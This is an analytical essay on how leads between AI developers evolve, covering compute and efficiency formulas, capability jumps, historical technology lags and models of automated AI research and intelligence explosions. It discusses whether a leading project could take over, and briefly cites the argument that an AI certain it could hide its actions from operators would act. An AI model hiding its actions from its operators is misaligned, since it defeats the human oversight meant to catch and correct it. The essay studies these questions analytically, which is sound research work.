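The 15-fold annual growth in effective compute is the product of growth in training compute and gains in algorithmic efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency improves twofold to sixfold. Effective compute therefore grows 10-fold to 30-fold a year, or 15-fold if efficiency triples. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives 10-fold as a conservative estimate. A project with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by twelve months if effective compute grows 10-fold a year, and by eight months if it grows 30-fold.

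Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The lead is one year if effective compute grows tenfold annually, and two years if it grows a little over threefold. The longer lead would apply to a follower that cannot get more chips and depends entirely on better algorithms.

### How fast efficiency improves

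The gain in efficiency is the least certain number in the formula. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) says that estimates disagree more on this input than on any other, and that sources differ by an order of magnitude. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates at the low end. They imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, which is a gain of three to four times a year. More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates the gain using the scale behind the ECI. According to Epoch AI's overview, the paper's main method gave six times a year and a more direct one gave ten, with a range from 2 to 400. The overview's best guess is ten times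 a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The post distinguishes catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing capability, from frontier progress, in which better algorithms produce new capabilities. Catch-up can be faster because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on data from stronger models. Catch-up is the relevant rate for a lag, which is the time a follower needs to match what the leader already has. Frontier progress determines how far the leader will have moved on by then.

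For a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI traced how the smallest amount of training compute sufficient for each score fell over time. The median rate of decline was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, MIRI estimates a rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The individual results ranged from a twofold fall per year at one score to a 30,000-fold fall at another. In the comments, a critic argued that such a wide spread made the method unreliable. The critic also suspected that a few wasteful models, such as xAI's Grok 3, had made the starting points too high. When MIRI removed Grok 3 and one of Meta's Llama models, the average result dropped to 44-fold and the median stayed at 16-fold. The two sides made fairly similar predictions of how far the compute needed to match a particular DeepSeek model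 would fall in a year. The critic predicted about 13-fold and MIRI predicted 20-fold.

MIRI also compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The newer one came out 7.5 months after the older, used about a tenth of the training compute and did better on tests. A tenfold saving in 7.5 months is about 40-fold a year. But the newer model reasons at length before answering, so Alibaba had partly traded training compute for more compute each time the model is used.

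The table below applies the main estimates to a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute. In the middle column, both projects' compute grows fivefold a year. In the last column, the follower's compute doesn't grow.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Lag if compute grows fivefold a year | Lag if the follower's compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 10 months | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 8 months | 15 months |
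| 10-fold | 7 months | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 6 months | 9 months |
| 60-fold | 5 months | 7 months |

Because the formula uses logarithms, the disagreement over efficiency matters less than it seems. If the follower can keep adding compute, raising the efficiency estimate from 3-fold to 60-fold only halves the lag. The disagreement matters much more for a follower whose supply of chips has stopped growing.

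### How well the formula fits real projects

The compute ratio has to compare two projects rather than two countries. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimates that the United States has five times China's compute, which at 15-fold growth would give a lag of seven months, but it expects China to be only three to six months behind. It attributes this to both countries dividing their chips among many companies and uses. It puts OpenAI's share of the world's advanced compute at 5–10% and DeepSeek's at barely 1%. A ratio between five and ten gives a lag of seven to ten months, which is fairly close to the six to eight months by which DeepSeek trailed the frontier in August 2026, judging by release dates.

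The ratio of total compute is a poor predictor of Google's position. AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, more than OpenAI, yet Google's best model in August was about five months behind the frontier. Google uses some of its chips for other things, and that model came from its line of smaller models. Even so, total compute would have put the companies in the wrong order. Ideally, the ratio would include only the compute each project uses for training and research on frontier models, but companies seldom disclose that figure.

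The assumption of shared algorithms is also only partly true. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They separated the effects of training compute, progress shared by all developers, and advantages particular to one company on benchmark scores, using one benchmark. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly three to four times a year. Among smaller models, however, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others.

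Those company advantages are least certain at the frontier, where they matter most for a lead. Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates of the compute behind the large proprietary models, and their figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to distinguish from those for small developers. They also left out reasoning models. The evidence therefore supports treating algorithms as shared at the frontier, as a first approximation, but it cannot rule out a severalfold private advantage.

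Such an advantage multiplies the ratio. If a leader with ten times the compute also gets three times as much from each unit of it, the effective ratio is 30, and at 15-fold growth the lag rises from 10 months to 15. If the follower has the threefold edge instead, the lag falls to about five months. Some of the efficiency figures also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI reports an objection by Parker Whitfill that this assumption may have made one such estimate up to nine times too high.

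A method that everyone knows may still help some projects more than others. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at a small scale and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more compute. If new methods generally work better at larger scale, a project with little compute gains less from them, and its lag will be longer than an estimate based on average figures.

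The formula also keeps the compute ratio constant, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest spenders have raised their investment faster than others. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and the follower's threefold, while efficiency triples each year for both. If the leader has ten times the follower's compute today, the follower is about 13 months behind. A year later the ratio is nearly 17 and the lag has grown to 15 months, even though both projects are improving quickly and neither hides anything.

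If compute growth slowed for everyone, lags would lengthen. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts such a slowdown, because larger projects take longer to complete and investors want to see results before they pay for the next expansion. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency tripled, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 15 months behind instead of ten. By contrast, Pilz and colleagues write that where performance has a ceiling, as in recognising handwritten digits, the leader runs out of room to improve and the others catch up. All of this applies only to followers that train their own models, since a follower that steals or downloads one can skip the wait.

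If algorithmic discovery sped up equally for everyone, these lags would shorten, though by less than the earlier formula for ideas suggests. If shared algorithms improved ten times as fast while compute kept growing fivefold a year, the growth rate in the denominator would be ln 5 + 10 × ln 3, or about 12.6. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 2.2 months behind instead of ten. The leader would still have ten times as much effective compute, and could use it to train a stronger model or run ten times as many copies of the same model.

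## What a sudden jump in capability does to a lead

When progress is smooth, a project that is three months ahead has AI that is better by three months' worth of progress. A sudden jump can make this capability lead much larger while the clock-time lead stays at three months. Suppose two projects each gain 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, and the leader is three months, or 3.5 points, ahead. The leader then makes a discovery worth five years of progress, or 70 points. Its capability lead rises at once to 73.5 points, which is more than five years' worth of progress. If the follower repeats the discovery three months later, the capability lead drops back to 3.5 points.

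Let τ be the lag before the jump, J the size of the jump in years of progress at the old rate, and d the time the follower takes to repeat it. Until the follower does so,

capability lead = (τ + J) × progress per year

clock-time lead = the longer of τ and d

If the follower never makes the discovery and has to make the same progress at the old pace, the clock-time lead is τ + J, which here is five years and three months. The same discovery can give a lead of three months or of more than five years, depending on how quickly others can repeat it.

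A follower may also make the discovery first. A jump worth five years of progress is about ten times the present lag of the best Chinese and open-weight models, so any of their developers that made the discovery would immediately take the lead. If jumps of that size are likely, today's lead matters mainly as evidence of who will make the next one.

### The length of a takeoff and the usual lag

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual lag between rivals. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before any other begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side. If its length is intermediate, either outcome is possible. To estimate the usual lag, he collected dates for six technologies that both superpowers considered strategically important.

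| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
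| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

Some of these lags depend on what one counts as having the technology. The 36-month lag listed for the fusion bomb doesn't match the years beside it. It fits if one counts to November 1955, when the Soviet Union tested a full two-stage design, rather than to its more limited bomb of 1953. For intercontinental missiles, the definition can even change which country came first. The Soviet Union successfully tested one in August 1957, so Bostrom's later dates presumably refer to missiles in service.

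Bostrom concludes that strategic projects typically lag by a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. Today's lag of four to seven months for the best Chinese and open-weight models is close to the shorter lags in the table. Anthropic and OpenAI were three weeks apart in August 2026, a smaller gap than any in the table. If that gap reflects the two companies' actual capabilities, they could go through even a two-month takeoff largely together, but not one lasting a few days.

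These lags apply only to the nearest rival. Britain tested a fission bomb seven years after the United States, France 15 years after, and China 19 years after. The Soviet Union had help from espionage in some of these races, and simply knowing that something is possible encourages others to try it.

Bostrom thought that globalisation and surveillance might shorten lags further, but he did not expect them to disappear. If two projects take different approaches and one works better, the other project may need many months to switch, even if it can watch its rival closely. He also warned that imitation may stop helping a follower that is too far behind, because a project that lacks the leader's tools and methods may be unable to use the leader's latest ideas, much as a cyclist who drops well back loses the shelter of the riders in front. A large jump could put followers that far behind, and d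 would then be longer than the lags people are used to.

The total length of a takeoff can also be misleading. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with the leader six months ahead. The AI takes nine months to reach the point where it contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader then finishes three months before the follower reaches the nine-month mark. A forecaster should therefore compare the usual lag with the length of the steepest part of the takeoff, which is three months in this example and zero in a true jump.

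### Whether a worse version comes first

Assumption 1 of the argument against a runaway leader rules out sudden jumps in capability. Christiano (2018) made the best-known case for this assumption in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse AI first. He expected the worse AI to bring almost the same rate of growth and almost the same military capabilities as the better AI, which would then arrive in a world that had already changed a great deal.

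Part of the reason is financial. Christiano argued that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over. That AI's owner would have made "absurd profits" for those six months.

Humans are the obvious counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, yet they have developed almost no technology. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, and that features nobody is optimising often change abruptly. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so he expected it to rise much more steadily. He also doubted that general intelligence depends on one missing ingredient, because he thought such cases were uncommon in the history of technology and that past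 AI applications had owed relatively little to single insights.

Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He accepted that some worse version always comes first, but he rejected the inference that a small difference in technology means a small difference in effect. He pointed out that an hour before the first nuclear reactor went critical, there was a reactor that was almost critical, and it produced very little power.

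Nuclear chain reactions show why a threshold can matter so much. Neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons. If each generation is 0.999 times as large as the one before, after 10,000 generations there is only one neutron for every 22,000 at the start. If each is 1.001 times as large, the number grows 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI could behave this way, with a system just below the threshold achieving little and one just above it improving without limit.

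His second reply was that a system with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not be 95% as capable as one with all of them. He thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, contained little that was new to AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes an older version of this argument, about a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added". Yudkowsky read the chimpanzee case the same way. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a species that could build nuclear plants, so small changes can have very large effects.

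He added that an AI's surroundings have thresholds too, even if its abilities grow smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but one that was sure of hiding everything could act.

Yudkowsky's examples show that technology can improve smoothly and still have sudden effects. They don't show how often this happens, since he chose cases in which it did. Christiano's point about optimisation is a good reason to expect fewer surprises in the abilities developers work hardest to improve. It is a weaker reason for abilities that earn little until they are complete.

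The effect of a jump on a lead also depends on how long before the jump the worse version appeared. If the leader had it two years earlier, rivals trailing by four to seven months will have it by the time of the jump. In Christiano's example, the worse version appears six months before the better one, so a rival seven months behind would have neither when the jump came. Yudkowsky thought the interval could be a month or an hour. In that case, only the leader would have had the worse version before the jump, and it would not protect anyone else.

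Rivals with strong AI of their own could at least use it to defend themselves after a jump. Drexler, whom Issawiki quotes, thinks any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world where AI was already very capable. But he also expects that some of that earlier AI could be decisive in the hands of a clever and well-funded group, so a dangerous lead could arise before any jump.

### How often other technologies have jumped

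Grace's research group, AI Impacts, looked for jumps in the history of technology. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the energy of particle accelerators. The researchers started from about 90 suggestions. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that many of these came from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty, and that the researchers also searched for images of graphs with abrupt rises. They then favoured cases that looked likely to contain a jump and had usable data, so the results are a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends.

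Following Grace's definition, the researchers measured each jump as the number of years the progress would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years that actually passed. If a measure made 100 years of progress in five years, for example, the discontinuity was 95 years. They recorded every discontinuity of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

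Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The researchers counted 88 discontinuities in total and judged 20 of them robust. Ten events produced all the large and robust discontinuities, including the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. On average, these discontinuities made up about 14% of a trend's total progress.

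The pattern of jumps gives some support to Christiano's view. Jumps were most common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun. The 16 trends of that kind averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. But people usually care about a combination of features, including cost, and trade one against another. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear jump in their explosive power per dollar, although the evidence on cost was weak.

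Several of the largest jumps also fit Yudkowsky's argument about thresholds. Aeroplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but their speed didn't matter for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. In 1919 one did, at about four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped suddenly, but someone who followed the range of aeroplanes could have seen it coming.

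Jumps often came with a lasting change of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance) had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. Around the time of a 140-year jump in 1987, the rate rose to 5.7 degrees a year, or 14 times as fast. If the five-year discovery in the earlier example also made the leader 14 times as fast, then in the three months before the follower repeated it, the leader would make another three and a half years of progress at the old rate. The follower would still be that far behind after repeating the discovery.

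The study found no discontinuity of ten years or more in either of the two AI trends it included. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, where the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare with the 2012 winner, AlexNet. But ten years is a very high threshold for a field in which rivals are months apart. In 2008 the best chess program was about four years ahead of the trend, which was too small a jump to count. A four-year jump would be eight times as long as a six-month lag, so assumption 1 could fail badly for AI without a jump large enough for this study to count.

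The fission bomb is the one case in which both the size of a jump and the time before a rival repeated it are well documented. For 49 months, only the United States had the bomb, which was 7,000 years ahead of trend on one measure, yet it did not take over the world. Whether it could have is disputed. In Katja Grace's reading group, one participant thought the United States could have achieved world domination by attacking Soviet cities in the first year and then rapidly producing more bombs. Another replied that losing a few cities would not have crippled the Soviet Union, which had recovered from losing a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. So even an enormous advantage on one measure, held for four years, may not be enough to take over the world if the owner has only a few copies of the technology.

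### A steady index and a test that jumped

Recent AI progress looks smooth or abrupt depending on the measure. Epoch AI's index has risen fairly steadily since September 2024. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments function, have risen abruptly. After the test's release in March, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best score of 0.5% in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in early September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

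This rise would not look large under AI Impacts' method, which requires at least two earlier points to establish a trend. In March there were no earlier scores to compare with. From March to July, the best score rose by about 7.4 points a month, and measured against that trend, GPT-6 Astra's score came only about three months early. New benchmarks often start near zero because their designers choose tasks that current models fail.

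Scores can also jump on tasks that require many steps in a row to go right. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the task 0.95^100, or 0.6%, of the time. At 99.5% per step, it will complete it 61% of the time. This tenfold cut in errors is a considerable improvement, but on a test of single steps it would only raise the score from 95% to 99.5%. ARC-AGI-3 may not work this way.

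A model's score depends partly on the software around it. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the program that presents the test to a model and passes back its moves. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. A rival that copied the second harness might therefore raise its score a good deal without better AI. Only the score from the standard harness can be compared fairly with those from March and July.

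GPT-6 Astra's result on the general index was much less dramatic. Epoch AI gave it 167, which is 4.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score from June. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, a gain of that size would take nearly four months, and it came in about three. This suggests the model arrived roughly a month ahead of the trend, but that difference may not be real because each score has a margin of error of about three points.

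A smooth trend in Epoch AI's index is weak evidence that no important ability has jumped, because the index combines many tests and a sharp rise in one field barely moves the total. For example, an advantage in finding and exploiting software flaws could matter a great deal to a lead without showing up clearly in the index. Forecasters therefore need separate measures of the few abilities that could give a project power over its rivals, but these abilities often have the fewest good tests.

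The reasoning models of late 2024 are the closest recent equivalent of a missing ingredient. Models with that kind of reasoning have gained 8 points a year more than models without it. DeepSeek repeated the discovery at most 4.3 months after OpenAI's first release. Over that time, the faster pace alone gave OpenAI an edge of only about three points, though OpenAI may have had its model for some time before releasing it.

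More than one project can also make the same jump independently. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both made unusually large advances in cyber capability in April 2026. Open-weight developers were suddenly further behind, but Anthropic and OpenAI were still almost level on the general index in August. If such a jump comes from larger training runs, which the biggest projects tend to do at about the same time, it will mostly widen their lead over smaller projects. A single company is more likely to pull away from its nearest rival through a method the rival lacks and can't quickly work out.

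## What automated AI research does to a lead

If a project's AI can do AI research, the project may speed up without any single great discovery. The extra speed comes from the project's own AI, so a rival gets none of it until it builds an AI that is good enough or obtains the leader's.

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine that surpassed humans at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Recent work is mostly about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except computing power, including algorithms, training data and ways of using a trained model. An explosion isn't guaranteed, because research may get harder faster than the AI gets better at it.

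### Speeding up or fizzling out

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. At the start, a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough improvements to halve the computing power each AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

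The next halving takes more papers, because the easiest ideas are gone. If it takes six, two AI researchers need three months to write them. If the halving after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Each doubling of the workforce then takes longer than the last, and progress slows toward a stop. But if each halving takes only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the second halving takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. In the model, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into eight months, though in reality some limit would stop the process first.

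The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software counts as doubled when the same chips can do twice as much useful research, either because they run twice as many AI researchers or because each one has become better. Once AI does all the research, doubling the software doubles the workforce, so

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

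Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The toy model's two cases correspond to r values of about 0.6 and 1.7.

To see what r does to a lead, suppose that the leader's first doubling takes one month, and that a follower with the same chips automates its research four months later. The formula then gives these gaps:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Gap in software when the follower starts | Gap four months later |
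|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 2.9 doublings | 1.5 doublings |
| 1 | The same | 4 doublings | 4 doublings |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 5 doublings | 12.9 doublings |

In every row the follower stays four months behind the leader. But with r at 1.2, that gap eventually amounts to 12.9 doublings, which makes the leader's software more than 7,000 times as good by this measure. With r at 3, the leader would reach whatever limit software has within 81 days, before the follower had started.

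Researchers can estimate r before any AI does research on its own by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of the human workforce improving it. The best data come from Epoch AI's work on computer vision, which put r at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems. Eth and Davidson raised these figures because they measure only efficiency and leave out most gains in ability. They then lowered the figures because growing computing power had let researchers run more and larger experiments every year. They settled on an r of about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips.

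### Three years of progress in four months

Davidson and Thomas Houlden built a fuller model in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It starts when one developer fully automates its research, replacing each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability that think 30 times as fast. The model assumes that the developer's stock of chips then stays constant and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe or legal. Three parameters largely determine the results.

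| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |

Davidson and Houlden based their estimate of the initial speed-up partly on surveys of AI researchers and partly on simple economic models, most of which gave figures between 10 and 28. They chose a lower median to be cautious.

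They reached their value for r through a series of judgements, starting from Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4. They doubled it because more efficient training also allows more capable AI, then raised it to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 1.7 because the stock of chips is fixed, and to 1.2 because they expected the easiest ideas to be gone by then. A few different judgements would have put the median below 1.

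The model also accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace by only about 23%, so any acceleration is much gentler than in the toy model. With r at 3, each doubling takes 87% as long as the last, compared with 63% under the earlier formula.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of runs, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in about 40% it did so within four months. It made at least ten years of progress within one year in about 20% of runs, and within four months in about 10%. A year of progress means what AI recently gained in a year from better software and more compute combined. They attribute half of that gain to software, so six years of software progress at the usual pace count as only three years of AI progress. They add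 that "the exact numbers here are obviously not to be trusted".

Suppose the leader automates its research four months before an equally well-equipped follower, and makes three years of progress in those four months. Three years of progress at the recent rate is 42 points on Epoch AI's index. Before the takeoff, a four-month lag amounted to less than five points.

Because the follower stays four months behind, the capability lead at any moment equals what the leader gained in the previous four months. The model's 40% is therefore also the chance that a four-month lead will at some point amount to at least three years of progress. For a one-year lead, the chance is 60%. The best Chinese and open-weight models trail by four to seven months. Their developers have less compute than the leader, but if they had as much, the chance for a lead of that size would be between 40% and 60%.

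Anthropic and OpenAI were about three weeks apart in August 2026. If progress became ten times as fast, a three-week lead would equal about seven months of progress at the old rate. Davidson and Houlden think that averaging ten times the old pace for a year is possible but unlikely, and that thirty times would take a radically new approach to AI.

The speed-up would probably arrive gradually. In a variant of the model, AI's contribution to research grows over five years until research is fully automated. The chance of three years of progress within four months then rises to 48%, but mainly because Davidson and Houlden also gave this variant more favourable values for r and for the distance to the limits.

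### What widens or narrows the gap

The capability lead would shrink once the leader neared the limits of software. If the leader stopped completely, a follower four months behind would catch up four months later. A leader that wanted to make its advantage permanent would have to do so before then.

Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate research will take about 10^28 calculations to train, while a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. Matching human learning would make training about 10,000 times as efficient, with a range from a hundred to a million times. They guess that better data and learning algorithms could multiply that gain by another 10,000 to ten billion. The effective compute used in AI has grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten counts as one year of progress.

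Training also takes time, about three months for a new frontier model according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls the time for one cycle of self-improvement the generation time, and proves that capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, so the result rules out only the most extreme scenario. The paper also warns that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-takes-all outcome more likely.

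Developers could shorten the cycle by using some of their efficiency gains to train faster. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, a project could make each training run a third as long and still train with ten times as much effective compute. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining to their model, the results barely changed.

If a new generation of models arrives every three months, a project four months behind is a little more than one generation behind, and a project three weeks behind is using the same generation as the leader most of the time. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) counts the full delay before an improvement makes research more productive, including the time to evaluate and deploy a new system. Two projects with equally good models could therefore progress at different speeds if one starts using each new model within days and the other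 takes weeks.

A shortage of compute for experiments could slow the loop much more. A million AI researchers are of little use if they all have to wait for the same chips. Eth and Davidson expect them to find ways around this, such as catching bugs before an experiment starts, stopping it once the result is clear, and testing ideas on small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

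Small experiments may be a poor guide, though, since some methods, like the transformer, work much better at a large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually bring no further gain until the project has more compute. A leader could then discover years' worth of algorithms in a few months and still have to wait for more chips before its AI got much better.

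#### When the follower has fewer chips

Unequal compute breaks the constant lag. A project with fewer chips runs fewer AI researchers and fewer experiments, so it covers the same path more slowly. In models of this kind, the pace at a given level of software is proportional to compute raised to a power, which Davidson and Houlden put at 0.6. If neither project learns from the other, then

lead in time = initial lead + (k − 1) × t

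where t is the time since the leader automated its research, and k = (leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)^0.6. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has a k of about 4, so it takes four months to do what the leader does in one. If it started four months behind, then after the leader's first four months the lead is 4 + 3 × 4 = 16 months. If the follower has half the leader's compute, k is about 1.5 and the lead grows to only six months.

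Under ordinary progress, a project with a tenth of the leader's compute lags by roughly ten months, and the lag stays constant as long as the compute ratio does. Once research is automated, the lag grows for as long as the intelligence explosion lasts and the leader's discoveries stay secret. This is probably the strongest reason to expect a large project to pull away from a small one, but it doesn't apply to two companies with about the same number of chips.

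#### When the leader keeps its research AI to itself

Davidson and Houlden assume that the developer uses its research AI only internally. If it sold access from the first day, the follower wouldn't have to wait four months for the speed-up. In their median case, software progress becomes eight times as fast while the amount of compute stays fixed. Software had accounted for half of all progress, so overall progress becomes four times as fast.

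If the leader keeps the system private and the pace stays constant, the leader makes 16 months of progress before the follower starts, and the lead stays at four months in time. If both projects use the system from the first day, the capability lead stays at four months' worth of progress, which the follower can now make in one month. In this example, keeping the system private makes the lead four times as large in both time and capability.

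#### When software is not enough

If the software loop stalls, AI could still speed up chip design, and robots could later speed up chip production. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts the chance of accelerating progress at about 50% for software alone, 75% if AI also automates chip design, and 90% if it automates chip production as well. These figures leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles.

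The later loops are slower, because getting a new chip design into production takes many months and building a new factory takes years. They would also involve other countries. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among the owners of chips and algorithms, most likely in the United States. An explosion that depended on chip technology would also give some power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which host important parts of the semiconductor industry. One that depended on factories and robots would favour countries with a strong industrial base, such as China. A company that led in software could therefore gain several years of progress, run out of software improvements, and then depend on partners or rivals for the next stage.

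### How fast forecasters expect it to go

The best-known detailed forecast is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly automates its own development. It assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. This is an AI that does the work of a company's best programmer, but faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. The forecast then estimates how long people would need to reach each further milestone without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work.

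| Milestone | Median date | Speed-up of software progress | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5-fold | About 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | July 2027 | 25-fold | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250-fold | 95 years |
| Superintelligence in every field | April 2028 | 2,000-fold | |

The milestones are four or five months apart, so a follower four months behind would stay about one milestone behind. In July 2027, the leader's AI would speed up its research 25-fold, while the follower's AI would speed up its own only fivefold. By November the gap would amount to 19 years of human research, though the follower would close it by the following spring.

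These estimates are very uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and they say they relied heavily on intuition. Davidson and Houlden's model gives a roughly 20% chance of an explosion faster than this median.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced the forecasters' earlier model in December 2025, predicts that coding will be fully automated three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the forecasters now assume that AI will speed up research less before then. If so, today's ranking of projects has several more years to change before progress comes mainly from AI improving AI.

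A much simpler model, with eight parameters compared with the AI Futures Model's 33, gives dates in the same range. It is described in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In the model's median run, AI does more than 99% of AI research by late 2032. In most runs, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035. The model's developer concludes that existing trends could produce extremely powerful AI in the 2030s even if coding is never fully automated and AI never acquires superhuman judgement about which research to pursue.

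According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would last beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. Davidson and Houlden equate that to about one year of AI progress. If Erdil and Barnett are right, a software explosion could add at most about a year's worth of progress to the leader's advantage, however long the follower took to start. A three-year gap would require three orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden expect several, but they base this on their estimate of how far software is from its limits, which is their least certain parameter.

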